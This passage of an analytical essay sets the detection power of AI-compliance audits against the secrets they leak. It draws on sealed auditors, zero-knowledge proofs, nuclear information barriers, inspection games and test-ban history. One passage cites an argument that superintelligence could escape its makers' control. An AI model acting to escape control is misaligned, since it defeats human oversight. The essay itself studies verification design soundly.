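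The ledger, which charged for whatever the student could now work out, did help against students who asked for a full solution to the same problem with different numbers. With one of the two models, this trick worked 58 percent of the time under the limit that reset and 8 percent of the time under the ledger. An auditor's ledger would need to recognise related questions in the same way.

*BR-MoE* (2026), a privacy system for traffic data, counts the leakage from each query before it delivers the answer, even if delivery then fails. It keeps one running total for all recipients because they might pool what they learn. A running total can also overstate leakage. In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026), which counted a fixed amount for each word fragment, the measured leakage was only about 17 percent of the recorded total.

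Counting every verdict as two bits would be much further off for the random checks in the running example, because two bits is about 175 times the average information each of those verdicts carries. The ledger could instead count each verdict according to how unlikely it was. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a clean verdict would count as 0.0014 bits and a flag as about 10, so a quarter with 228 clean verdicts would use a third of a bit. This works only while the questions are fixed and both sides accept the measured false-alarm rate. If the verifier can write its own questions, the inspected party cannot know which answers the verifier expected, so it will probably insist on counting the full two bits.

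## Ways to detect more for each bit leaked

Much of this leakage is avoidable. A verifier that checks 228 records receives 228 separate answers, when it only wants to know whether any record breaks the agreement. An auditor that never made mistakes could answer that question without leaking anything. The unavoidable part of the trade-off arises because real auditors make mistakes, their alarms need follow-up, and some rules depend on judgement.

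### One verdict for many records

The auditor could read all 228 records inside the sealed environment and release one verdict for the whole pool. This would cut the maximum leakage from 456 bits to 2. The probability of detection would stay at 90 percent, because the auditor would still read the same records.

The drawback is that one false flag makes the whole pool fail. If the auditor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of good records, a compliant developer's pool has about a 20 percent chance (1 − 0.999^228) of containing at least one false flag. Separate verdicts would produce just as many false flags, but the verifier could see that only one record in 228 was in doubt. Requiring two flags would cut false alarms to 2 percent but also cut detection to about 72 percent.

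A second check inside the environment works better. When the first auditor flags a record, a different auditor checks it, and the environment reports a violation only if both flag it. If each auditor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of good records and their errors are unrelated, both will flag one good record in a million. The check helps much less if their errors are as strongly correlated as those of the language models that Hossain and colleagues tested.

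| Second check | False alarm for a pool of 228 | False alarm for all 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | almost 100% |
| Errors unrelated to the first | 0.02% | 1% |
| Errors correlated at 0.56 | 12% | over 99% |

The last column matters because a larger pool does not raise the maximum leakage. With a reliable second check, the auditor could read the entire archive and still release only one verdict. Computing costs and the auditor's skill, not sample size, would then limit detection.

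A larger pool can also make up for bad records that the second check wrongly dismisses. Suppose each auditor recognises 80 percent of bad records, independently of the other. A pool of 228 records then has a 77 percent chance of exposing the violation with two auditors, compared with 84 percent with one. Enlarging the pool to about 360 would raise the two-auditor chance to 90 percent.

Pooling has two other drawbacks. A verdict on the pool does not identify the suspicious record, and naming one record among 228 takes up to 7.8 more bits. The verifier also must not choose the pools, because it could request two that differ by a single record, compare the verdicts, and often learn the answer for that record alone.

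### Fixed questions and early stopping

A pooled verdict needs a question that applies to every record, so the parties have to agree on the questions beforehand. If the agreement had ten rules and the auditor released one pooled verdict on each, the answers could carry at most 20 bits per quarter, compared with 80 for Rowstron's 40 free-form questions. Cankaya's design could enforce the agreed list of questions, because very simple hardware can confirm that both parties have signed a program before the environment runs it.

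Missile inspectors have worked with a fixed question before, which was whether a missile was an SS-20 or an SS-25. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20, but the two looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how experts built radiation equipment that told the two apart by their neutron signatures.

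However, a developer that knows the list can look for violations that the list misses. The verifier will want to add questions as it learns of new tricks, but the developer can refuse. One compromise would be to revise the list once a year, after both sides have tried the proposed questions on invented records. If the developer must keep its old records, the new questions can cover past work too.

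The verifier can also ask fewer queries by stopping early. If false alarms never happened, it could stop at the first flag, but a compliant developer would never trigger one and would still face all 228 queries. Early stopping helps compliant developers more when false alarms are common, because the verifier then has to count flags, and the count may become convincing well before the planned end.

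If the auditor flags every bad record and 1 percent of good ones, it will flag about 1 percent of a compliant developer's records and 2 percent of the violator's. With a fixed sample, the verifier needs about 1,300 checks to have a 90 percent chance of detection and at most a 5 percent risk of a wrongful finding. A sequential test updates the odds after every check and stops once they strongly favour compliance or violation. It needs about 650 checks on average for the same error rates.

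The stopping time reveals information. In this example, a run without flags ends after about 224 checks with a verdict of compliance, and each flag adds about 70 checks. A verifier that knows when a compliant developer's test ended can work out how many flags were raised, which matters if unusual jobs attract more flags. The parties can prevent this by running the test inside the environment and releasing the verdict at a set time. Early stopping then saves computing but does not reduce leakage, since the test releases a single verdict either way.

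Longer exchanges can leak in similar ways. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines debates between AI systems, which are meant to help a weaker judge check an answer. It finds that disclosures can add up to a substantial amount even when the transcripts are accurate, and it recommends also counting what an aborted exchange reveals. A verifier that abandons one line of questions and starts another should therefore not get a new budget.

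### From hashed records to a minimal release

These remedies assume that the developer cannot alter its records and that neither side can corrupt the sealed environment. Cankaya's architecture is designed to protect both the records and the environment without a chip that rival states would all have to trust.

Taps, the devices on the network cables, send their hashes without timestamps, because a malicious tap could hide data in a timestamp's final digits. Each party records the arrival times instead. The developer also recomputes every hash from its own copy of the traffic, so it would notice if a tap sent anything else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a tap.

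The verifier begins an audit by sending randomly chosen hashes into the environment over a one-way optical link. The developer must supply the matching data and any details needed to repeat the computation.

At least three computers then evaluate the data in isolated enclosures within the developer's data centre. The developer trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies another. Each rebuilds the original files, repeats the AI computation and screens the result for violations. Fast, untrusted chips can do the heavy computation under the control of a small trusted device. The device gives them the inputs but not the developer's claimed output, so a compromised chip cannot copy it.

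The environment releases a verdict only if the computers agree on it. For a clean sample, the release might contain only the hashes the verifier asked about, which the verifier already had. For a violation, the release could identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

The comparison works only if honest computers get identical results. AI chips can add the same numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. The differences look like random noise, and a cheater could hide data in them or blame them for a mismatch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), also by Cankaya, concludes that a verifier can exactly reproduce the results of modern systems if it knows the type of chip, the model's exact weights, the software, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the system processed together. Only the number of requests changes while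 the model runs. Exact replay would remove an important source of false alarms and so make large pools more practical for questions about which model ran.

The architecture itself also leaks information. The developer may label the hashes so that the verifier can target complete files of a particular kind. If each of 10,000 records carried one of four labels, the labels alone could convey up to 20,000 bits, far more than the verdicts do. Without labels, the verifier has to use long runs of neighbouring hashes instead.

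Even a stream of unlabelled hashes might show when a data centre was busy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns that a series of aggregate reports may reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, particularly if a rival combines the reports with satellite images and information on power use and hiring. The rival can also store the data and analyse it later with better tools. A limit on queries does not affect these disclosures, so the parties would have to count them separately.

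Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. Its parts still need engineering work and testing against attacks. The evaluation room would be the most sensitive part, because computers supplied by the verifier would handle the developer's weights and customer data there. Cankaya thinks a leak of even a few bits from that room could matter.

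### What warhead inspectors can see

Nuclear weapons researchers have built similar systems, called information barriers, on a smaller scale. An information barrier takes a revealing measurement but shows the inspector only an agreed result. Cankaya cites one called CIVET, which runs jointly developed software on simple hardware and reports whether an object passes or fails.

With an information barrier, the inspector no longer has to trust the warhead's owner, but both sides have to trust the barrier. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that X-ray imaging can't reveal a hidden function in a modern chip because the chip's features are too small. They built a barrier from about 500 ordinary analog components, such as resistors and transistors, each big enough to examine individually.

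The method sends neutrons of different energies through the object. Each isotope absorbs neutrons at characteristic energies, and slower neutrons reach the detector later, so the arrival times reveal what the object contains. The circuit discards everything outside agreed time windows, and the inspector sees only the counts from two windows, not the full spectrum. The raw signal passes through only 15 of the components.

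The inspector compares these counts with those from a "golden copy", a warhead that both sides accept as authentic, perhaps because it came from a randomly chosen deployed weapon. In the test, the circuit distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium from plates of depleted uranium, which stood in for the genuine object and the fake respectively.

An inspector could learn something about a warhead's design even from two counts, so the owner places a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam for both measurements. The inspector can still tell whether the two objects match, but cannot infer the design from the counts. Kowitt and colleagues leave some problems open, including how to certify the detector, the power supply and the neutron source.

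An auditor can use an approved model as a golden copy, meaning a trusted reference to compare with the model that ran. The auditor reports whether the two match and doesn't need to understand either. Auditors have no such reference for banned purposes, because people can pursue fraud or covert influence in many ways that look nothing like earlier cases.

### What a zero-knowledge proof hides

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed room. The developer proves that it knows secret data w for which C(x, w) = y, where the computation C, the input x and the result y are all public. For one job, w might include the model's weights, and y might be the verdict that the job used an approved model. The verifier learns nothing about w beyond what x and y imply.

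The proof hides w but not y, so a verifier that chooses the questions can still extract secrets from truthful answers. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs in a test of whether a model was trained on a given text. The test averages the log probabilities that the model assigns to the least probable fragments of the text, then compares the average with a threshold. A high average suggests that the model was trained on the text. The proof reveals only which side of the threshold the average falls on, but a verifier that submitted 1,000 texts could still learn up to 1,000 bits about the training data.

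Cryptographers can already prove several kinds of statements about AI. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) groups the proofs by whether they show that a particular model produced an output, that each training step used the declared data and weights, or that training had some agreed property. The last kind can take much less computation. For example, the developer can prove that a finished model performs as claimed on inputs the auditor chose, and the computation required does not depend on how long training took.

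Proofs about large models remain slow. For the 13-billion-parameter model in Cankaya's sampling example, proving a single pass over 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on one chip, so 228 proofs would take that chip 51 hours. Standard systems also require the developer to publish the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, which may be secret.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that requires less computing but leaks more. The developer commits to the intermediate values of a computation and opens only a sample of them, which the verifier sees. The paper discusses adding a zero-knowledge proof to hide the opened values. Security against a developer that can forge the values without restriction is still an open problem.

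Arms control researchers have also combined commitments with zero-knowledge proofs. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a "passport" for each warhead. Whenever a state moves, inspects or dismantles a warhead, it adds a commitment to that warhead's record and proves that the change obeyed the treaty, for instance that the warhead did not go to a prohibited location. The other side can later challenge selected entries and see their contents.

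Those challenges reveal real data, so they would need a budget even though the proofs do not. The proofs also don't show whether the records are true. Perry and Zhukov argue that states have strong reasons to keep their warhead databases accurate, since they could lose track of weapons if a database were false. A developer risks less by falsifying a job record, which is why Cankaya's taps record the traffic independently.

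### Why judgements resist zero-knowledge proof

Some checks depend on a person's judgement or a physical experiment, which no public computation can reproduce. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method works for all checks of this kind. In one of its examples, a company wants to show a partner that its secret drug molecule passes certain laboratory tests. The partner needs a sample of the molecule to run the tests, but a sample reveals the structure.

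The proof replaces the laboratory with a table of random bits. Each row stands for a possible molecule, each column for a test, and a zero means the molecule passed that test. The company claims to know a row that contains only zeros. With ten tests, the table would have 1,024 rows, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being all zeros, so about 37 percent of such tables would contain no molecule that passes every test.

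A cheating company can pick any row and send the messages an honest company would send if that row were all zeros. The messages look genuine, so the partner can expose the lie only by looking up a real entry in that row. To do this, the partner has to know which row to check, and the row is the secret. A method that reliably catches cheats therefore also reveals an honest company's molecule to its partner. Chiesa and colleagues show that the result holds even if the partner may learn part of the secret but not all of it. The result also extends to debates between two AI systems.

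The theorem does not rule out privacy for some individual judgements. It also does not apply to what a fixed language model would answer, because running a model is an ordinary computation. A developer could in principle prove that the agreed auditor returned "no banned use" for a record, but could not prove in the same way that a sensible person would agree.

Chiesa and colleagues get around the problem by having whoever makes the judgement digitally sign each question and answer. The developer then proves in zero knowledge that the signed answers support its claim. The verifier learns nothing else, but the signer sees the questions, and the verifier must trust the signer to sign only genuine answers. Between rival states, the signer would probably have to be something like the sealed auditor, so the proof would not remove the need for one.

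### Questions that still need a tight budget

The remedies work best when a question has a definite answer, such as whether a job ran an approved model. Daley mentions recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but adds that this does not show that a whole monitoring regime could do the same against a hostile state.

It is much harder to detect more for each bit leaked when the question is about meaning or purpose. Cankaya includes here the questions of whether a model's outputs show a banned use and whether to approve a new model. Suppose an auditor looking for banned uses wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless records. A pool of 228 harmless records would raise a false alarm 90 percent of the time. Requiring a second auditor to flag the same record would lower this only to 72 percent, if the second auditor had the same error rate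 and the two auditors' errors were correlated at 0.56. The verifier would need smaller pools, and therefore more verdicts, to learn anything useful.

A verifier would also want reasons, since "true" alone is hard to act on when reasonable people might disagree. Cankaya cites an automated inspector, built by Hausenloy and Li, that reports its confidence and the signals it relied on along with its verdict. Such an explanation may describe the methods the developer wants to hide.

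In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) try to control leakage from such systems by running generative models in sealed hardware, training them to avoid repeating private text word for word, and adding a module that suppresses answers whose meaning would reveal secrets. This could make explanations safer, but it offers less certainty than a fixed list of verdicts because software has to detect a secret in every form it might take.

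A developer could reasonably accept thousands of pooled checks to verify which models it ran, but allow only a few dozen questions about what it used them for.

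## Choosing the size of the budget

The verifier's detection target sets a minimum number of queries, and the inspected party's leakage cap sets a maximum. An acceptable budget exists only if the minimum is no larger than the maximum. For example, the inspected party may accept at most a few dozen queries when the verifier needs more, in which case no budget satisfies both.

### Whether the two limits leave any room

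Let p be the chance that one query exposes the violation, β the chance of a miss that the verifier will accept, L the leakage cap in bits, and b the number of bits counted per query. The budget n then has to satisfy:

ln(β) / ln(1 − p) ≤ n ≤ L / b

In the running example, p is 1 percent, and a 90 percent chance of detection takes 228 checks. For illustration, suppose the leakage cap is Rowstron's 80 bits. That figure follows from a limit on questions, and no developer has named it as the most leakage it would tolerate. At two bits per verdict, the cap allows 40 checks, which would find the violation only 33 percent of the time. The detection target requires 5.7 times as many checks as the cap allows, so no budget satisfies both.

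With only 40 queries, each one would have to catch the violation 5.6 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. Several changes could achieve that or come closer to it:

| Change to the example | Checks needed for 90% | Checks the cap allows | Best detection within the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 228 | 40 | 33% |
| Two possible verdicts instead of four | 228 | 80 | 55% |
| One pooled verdict for every six records | 38 | 40 | 91% |
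| Checks only on jobs that a screen picked out | 40 | 40 | 90% |
| A violation of 560 records instead of 100 | 40 | 40 | 90% |

The screen in the fourth row can be crude. Suppose software inside the sealed environment selects 80 of the 100 bad records along with 1,350 harmless ones, which is 14 percent of all the harmless records. About 5.6 percent of its selection is bad, which is enough. In the last row, the verifier would give up on reliably detecting smaller violations.

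The parties could also cap the average number of bits leaked. If false alarms are rare, 228 fixed checks leak only a few bits on average, so such a cap would allow them. Or the verifier could accept a detection probability below 90 percent, which makes sense if that is enough to deter cheating.

### How much detection deters a cheat

Suppose a developer gains G from cheating if nobody detects it, loses C if the verifier does, and gets zero if it complies. With detection probability P, complying is the better choice when:

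P × C > (1 − P) × G

This is the same as P > G / (G + C). At a detection probability of 33 percent, the penalty must be about twice the gain. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for arms control treaties.

Cankaya's rule, P × C > G, would require a penalty of three times the gain. It is stricter because it covers the case where a cheater keeps its gain after getting caught. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, treat both cases in cryptography. Their covert adversary will break a protocol's rules in any way that helps it, but would rather not get caught. In one version of their definition, an adversary that gets caught may still have learned the other party's secrets, which they compare to letting a bank robber keep the stolen money. In a stronger version, an adversary that gets caught learns nothing.

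The table shows what each rule requires in the running example.

| Penalty divided by gain | Checks if a caught cheater loses its gain | Checks if it keeps its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 (P above 50%) | no number is enough |
| 2 | 41 (P above 33%) | 69 (P above 50%) |
| 5 | 19 (P above 17%) | 23 (P above 20%) |
| 10 | 10 (P above 9%) | 11 (P above 10%) |

An AI developer caught with a secret model could easily keep the benefit, since it can copy the model's weights before anyone shuts the project down. Whether it keeps the benefit hardly matters when penalties are heavy, but when they are light it can determine whether the 80-bit cap allows enough checks.

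Making detection provable is one way to increase the penalty. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends Aumann and Lindell's approach so that an honest party that detects cheating receives a certificate it can publish. The certificate convinces outsiders without revealing the honest party's data, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party. If public proof raised the penalty from twice the gain to ten times the gain, the budget could fall from 41 checks to 10. Rowstron's auditor already signs its verdicts, but outsiders would still have to trust its judgement.

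False alarms raise the required detection probability. If a compliant developer faces a false alarm with probability α and loses F from each one, Avenhaus's condition becomes P > (G + αF) / (G + C). Suppose the penalty C is twice the gain G, the loss F is half the penalty, and a compliant developer has a false alarm in one of every five quarters. The required detection probability then rises from 33 to 40 percent.

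P also has to be the chance of detection that a cheater actually faces. Avenhaus illustrates this with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. In theory, inspectors should check passengers often enough that the chance of a check multiplied by the fine equals the fare, and the fines should then just cover the cost of the checks. In Munich, the chance of a check multiplied by the fine did roughly equal the fare, but the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors in time. A developer that can count inspections and wait for the last one has a similar advantage, so its chance of being caught is lower than the sampling formula implies.

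### When one more query stops being worthwhile

A deterrence threshold is of little use if nobody knows C or G. The parties might instead compare the harm from one more answer with the harm it could prevent. Let c be the cost of the leakage from one query. Let V be the loss from a missed violation, weighted by the chance that the developer is cheating. The expected total cost of n queries is:

c × n + V × (1 − p)^n

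The next query helps only if all the earlier ones missed and this one does not, which happens with probability p(1 − p)^n. It is worth asking while pV(1 − p)^n is greater than c. The verifier should therefore stop when the remaining chance of a miss is about:

(1 − p)^n ≈ c / (pV)

If the harm from each answer, c, is a thousandth of V, the verifier in the running example should stop when the chance of a miss reaches 10 percent, after about 228 queries. If c is a two-hundredth of V, it should stop at 50 percent, after 69 queries. At a hundredth, even the first query isn't worth asking. Halving c or doubling V adds about 69 queries, so misjudging either by a factor of two changes a large budget moderately but can reduce a small one to zero.

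As a party tries to catch smaller violations, the rule can justify a larger budget at first and then no checks at all. With c still at a thousandth of V, the budget would rise to roughly 350 checks if the violation were 20 records instead of 100. For a violation of ten records, the budget would be zero, because the chance that a single check finds one of them is too low to justify its leakage.

The calculation's main weakness is that it treats the chance of cheating as fixed, when the budget is supposed to change it. If 41 checks are enough to deter the developer, V falls to nearly zero and the rule sets the budget at zero, which gives the developer a reason to cheat again. The rule is better used to decide how many checks to add above the deterrence threshold, in case the developer misjudges its risks or has more to gain than the verifier supposed.

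A constant c is also doubtful for free-form questions, since later bits of an encryption key can be far more useful to a thief than the first ones. Leakage harms the developer, while a missed violation harms the verifier. The rule gives the best budget for the two together, but either might still reject it.

### Coe and Vaynman's two requirements

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask when both sides would accept arms control. Rivals rarely agree to stop an arms race, even though both would save money. The usual explanation is that they fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state often refuses the inspections that could dispel this fear because inspectors would learn things that could help its rival defeat it.

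In their model, the inspected state can try to arm secretly in each period. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the verifier detects it with probability τ. The verifier can respond with war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, all of which are costly to both sides. It can also offer the inspected state a more generous settlement in return for restraint. A deal without inspections, which relies on the verifier's own satellites and spies, is possible if:

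δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here S is the value the deal saves, W is what the inspected state could expect once newly armed, and V is now what it could expect if the deal collapsed. δ discounts the future. The left side is the largest reward the verifier can offer, multiplied by the chance that the inspected state would lose it by cheating. The right side is the temptation to cheat. The transparency requirement is the level of τ at which the two sides are equal.

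Inspections raise τ, but they may also improve the verifier's prospects in a conflict. A deal with inspections must therefore meet the same condition, with S and V recalculated for a better-informed verifier, and also a security requirement:

1 + δA + E ≤ 1 / (1 − δ)

A is what the verifier could expect from conflict while it has access. E is what the inspected state could expect if it expelled the inspectors and armed openly. The 1 on the left is the value of the current period, and the right side is the total value available to divide. If A and E are too large, no settlement can keep both parties in the deal.

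The two requirements can clash, as in this invented example. Let the total value be 100, so that δ is 0.99. Conflict would leave the verifier with 70 and the inspected state with 20, wasting 10. An attempt to arm costs 1 and has a one in ten chance of success. If it succeeds, the inspected state could expect 80. The deal without inspections then requires τ to be at least 44 percent. If the verifier's own intelligence gives a τ of only 20 percent, the two sides need inspections. Suppose each extra ten percentage points of detection also shifts some of the value of a conflict from the inspected state to the verifier.

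| Value shifted per ten points of detection | Minimum detection that deters | Maximum detection that is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 49% | 53% |
| 2.5 | 54% | 40% |

In the last row, no level of monitoring works. The minimum rises down the table because a better-informed verifier can demand a larger share of the settlement, which makes secret arming more attractive by comparison.

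In this model, the maximum depends on both how much the inspected state values its secrets and what the verifier could do with the information. Once the verifier would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal, the inspected state cannot safely reveal more. A leakage cap should therefore be lower for a rival that could quickly copy a training method than for one that lacks the chips to use it.

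Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, and monitoring would never have to be perfect. This implies that a leakproof auditor would be more valuable than a very sensitive one, because the parties could allow the leakproof auditor more queries to make up for the violations it misses.

The model assumes that the verifier never gets a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman expect a modest rate of false alarms to make little difference, but a high rate would make deals harder to sustain, since a compliant state might be punished anyway. In an online appendix, they extend the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results still hold.

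### Iraq and the missile treaty

Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of a missing middle ground is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear and biological work from the United States, which discovered important parts only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, so American intelligence alone was not enough. Inspectors would have needed access to the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing it. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also organised his protection.

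Saddam had reason to worry about what inspectors might pass on. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the Central Intelligence Agency had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

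Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse the most intrusive inspections, and that the 2003 war would have been avoidable. That seems too strong. By their own account, Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent inspections would have prevented that. The fear of spying still explains well why the disputes centred on the palaces and the security service.

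Both sides made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible by accepting less detection in return for much less exposure of their secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of nearly any missile site at any time, then concluded that these would expose too many of its own secrets. It later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor to pick out the banned missiles, knowing that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

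The size of the budget depends partly on what else is near the thing under inspection. Daley points out that one cluster of AI chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so evidence about a training run could also reveal how a state organises its security work. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) suggests that states should keep their largest training clusters apart from the computers that run military AI. This separation would raise the maximum query budget even if the questions stayed the same.

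### Whether a poor trade-off can still support a deal

Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could survive a trade-off that is far from ideal. They consider a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that a technology powerful enough to give the winner a decisive military advantage, which is the usual argument for racing, would also give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, could escape its makers' control, and could destroy democracy in the winning country. Two rational states should therefore prefer mutual restraint to victory, and each would race only if it expected the other to.

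Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. The printed table seems to swap the payoffs for the two mixed outcomes. To match their description, a state that races alone should get 2 and a state that holds back alone should get 0. With those values, a state does better by holding back if it is more than 11 percent sure its rival is complying. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, the state would have to be more than 50 percent sure.

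In the running example, a state that needs 50 percent confidence could rely on 40 clean checks only if it was already about 40 percent confident before they began. With 228 clean checks, 9 percent would be enough. At the 11 percent threshold, the state could start with about 8 percent confidence for 40 checks, or about 1 percent for 228. Katzke and Futerman add that states would accept a fairly high risk of exposing secrets to secure such a valuable agreement, which would raise the maximum as well as lower the minimum.

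This all depends on the payoffs. If a state believed that it could win safely, and valued sole victory at 12 rather than 2, restraint would not be worthwhile however much it trusted its rival. Daley starts from the same possibility of a decisive and lasting lead but draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that the leader would have no incentive to join. The disagreement is about whether the winner would survive, and leaders who are unsure may still demand strong verification.

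### Who decides what is adequate

Some scholars doubt that a calculation can settle the size of a budget. Daley, drawing on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, argues that instruments and error rates limit the plausible range, but that political actors decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. In 1963, for example, the United States wanted seven test-ban inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, and neither government derived its number from seismology.

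According to its publisher's summary, Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification* (2003) studies test-ban talks from Eisenhower to Clinton and finds that the assumptions behind American verification policy shaped domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement. The official standard has also changed with governments. In the 1970s the United States asked for "adequate" verification. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* says the Reagan administration replaced this with the stricter "effective" verification, which emphasised on-site inspections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, American officials have called a treaty effectively verifiable if they were confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond, but this definition sets no probability of detection. The Stimson Center notes that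 such assessments depend on assumptions about the other side's motives, the military value of cheating and the possible responses. These correspond roughly to the chance of cheating, G and C, which no test of an auditor can measure.

Daley also describes a feedback loop that can widen the gap between the two limits. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand a higher standard. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive monitoring, which makes the first state more afraid of spying. Better AI analysis can speed up this loop, because it extracts more secrets from the same answers.

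The objection is right about the final choice, but calculation can still inform the negotiation. Daley proposes that the two sides test monitoring systems together before their positions harden, using threat models agreed in advance, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. The tests would measure leakage under repeated queries as well as detection. The results would supply p, the auditor's error rates and the bits per answer, leaving negotiators fewer numbers to dispute. They would also show how many more checks and leaked bits each new demand would entail. Raising the target in the running example from 90 to 95 percent would take 67 more checks and leak up to 134 more bits. A politician who insisted on a 90 percent chance of finding a single bad record would have to defend making 9,000 of the 10,000 possible checks.

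## The dispute over test-ban inspections, 1958 to 1963

In 1958, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union began talks on a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the hardest to police, because seismographs could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. The American and British governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of tremors that might have been explosions. In 1963, after five years of talks, the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three.

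*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the dispute through 65 declassified American documents. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. They did not settle who would decide when an inspection was necessary, and the Soviet Union wanted a veto.

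A quota of inspections could avoid the veto. In May 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Eisenhower that if they fixed the number of visits beforehand, nobody would need to vote on each one. (The later Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty again required a vote.) Khrushchev didn't give a number but thought a small one would be enough, because the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect".

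### How many tremors looked like tests

After a series of American underground tests in late 1958, Air Force analysts concluded that small Soviet earthquakes were more common than scientists had thought, and harder to tell from explosions. Their estimate of the number of earthquakes was far too high, but the work was so secret that the error went unnoticed for several years. According to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1963), the Romanian delegate to the Geneva talks later exploited the error by quoting American politicians who admitted that the calculations had relied on earthquake records from 1932 to 1936. The American delegate had replied that his government used the best data it had at the time.

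The count also depended on the size of test the inspectors were supposed to catch. In June 1959 officials discussed a "budget of 100 inspections per year". John McCone, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, objected that 100 would cover every event above five kilotons but only about 5 percent of the smaller ones. In July Eisenhower's science adviser told him that the Soviet Union had about 1,715 tremors a year equivalent to a half-kiloton explosion. Unless inspectors visited all of them, he said, the chance of identifying even one of a series of tests below five kilotons was negligible.

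In February 1960, the United States made the problem manageable by proposing a ban that left out underground tests below a seismic magnitude of 4.75, equivalent to about 20 kilotons. American officials expected about 100 unidentified Soviet events a year above that threshold.

A cheater might still keep a larger test under the threshold by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. American physicists calculated that this could make the signal 200 times weaker, so a 100-kiloton test would look like a half-kiloton one. No inspection quota could solve this problem, because inspectors could only investigate tremors that had been detected.

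By July 1962 an American research programme called Vela had found fewer small Soviet tremors that could be confused with explosions. The Soviet government took this as proof that inspections were unnecessary, while the Americans thought it justified only reducing their number.

### From 20 inspections to seven

The main proposals for annual inspections on Soviet territory were:

| Date | Who proposed it | Inspections | Stated basis |
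|---|---|---|---|
| June 1959 | American officials, in private | 100 | a high chance of catching any violation |
| Mid-1960 | United States and United Kingdom | about 20 | a fifth of unidentified events above the threshold |
| July 1960 | Soviet Union | 3 | a political decision |
| May 1961 | United States and United Kingdom | 12 to 20 | one for every five events |
| November 1961 | Soviet Union | 0 | each country's own instruments were enough |
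| November 1962 | United States | 8 to 10 | better seismology |
| December 1962 | Soviet Union | 2 or 3 | a concession to get agreement |
| By March 1963 | United States and United Kingdom | 7 | partly science, partly a step towards the Soviet figure |
| July 1963 | Soviet Union | 0 | inspectors would spy |

The figure of 20 had the clearest link to seismology. An American paper from the Eisenhower years, in a collection hosted by ICAAD, insisted that any quota rest on "scientific facts and detection capabilities". In *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), Jacobson and Stein describe the sliding scale that replaced the fixed figure of 20 in May 1961. The quota would be 12 for up to 60 events above the threshold, and would rise by one for every five additional events, up to 20.

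The number of events came from seismology, but whether one in five was the right share to inspect was a judgement about deterrence. Christian Herter, then acting secretary of state, had told colleagues in 1959 that Eisenhower wanted only "a reasonable level of deterrence".

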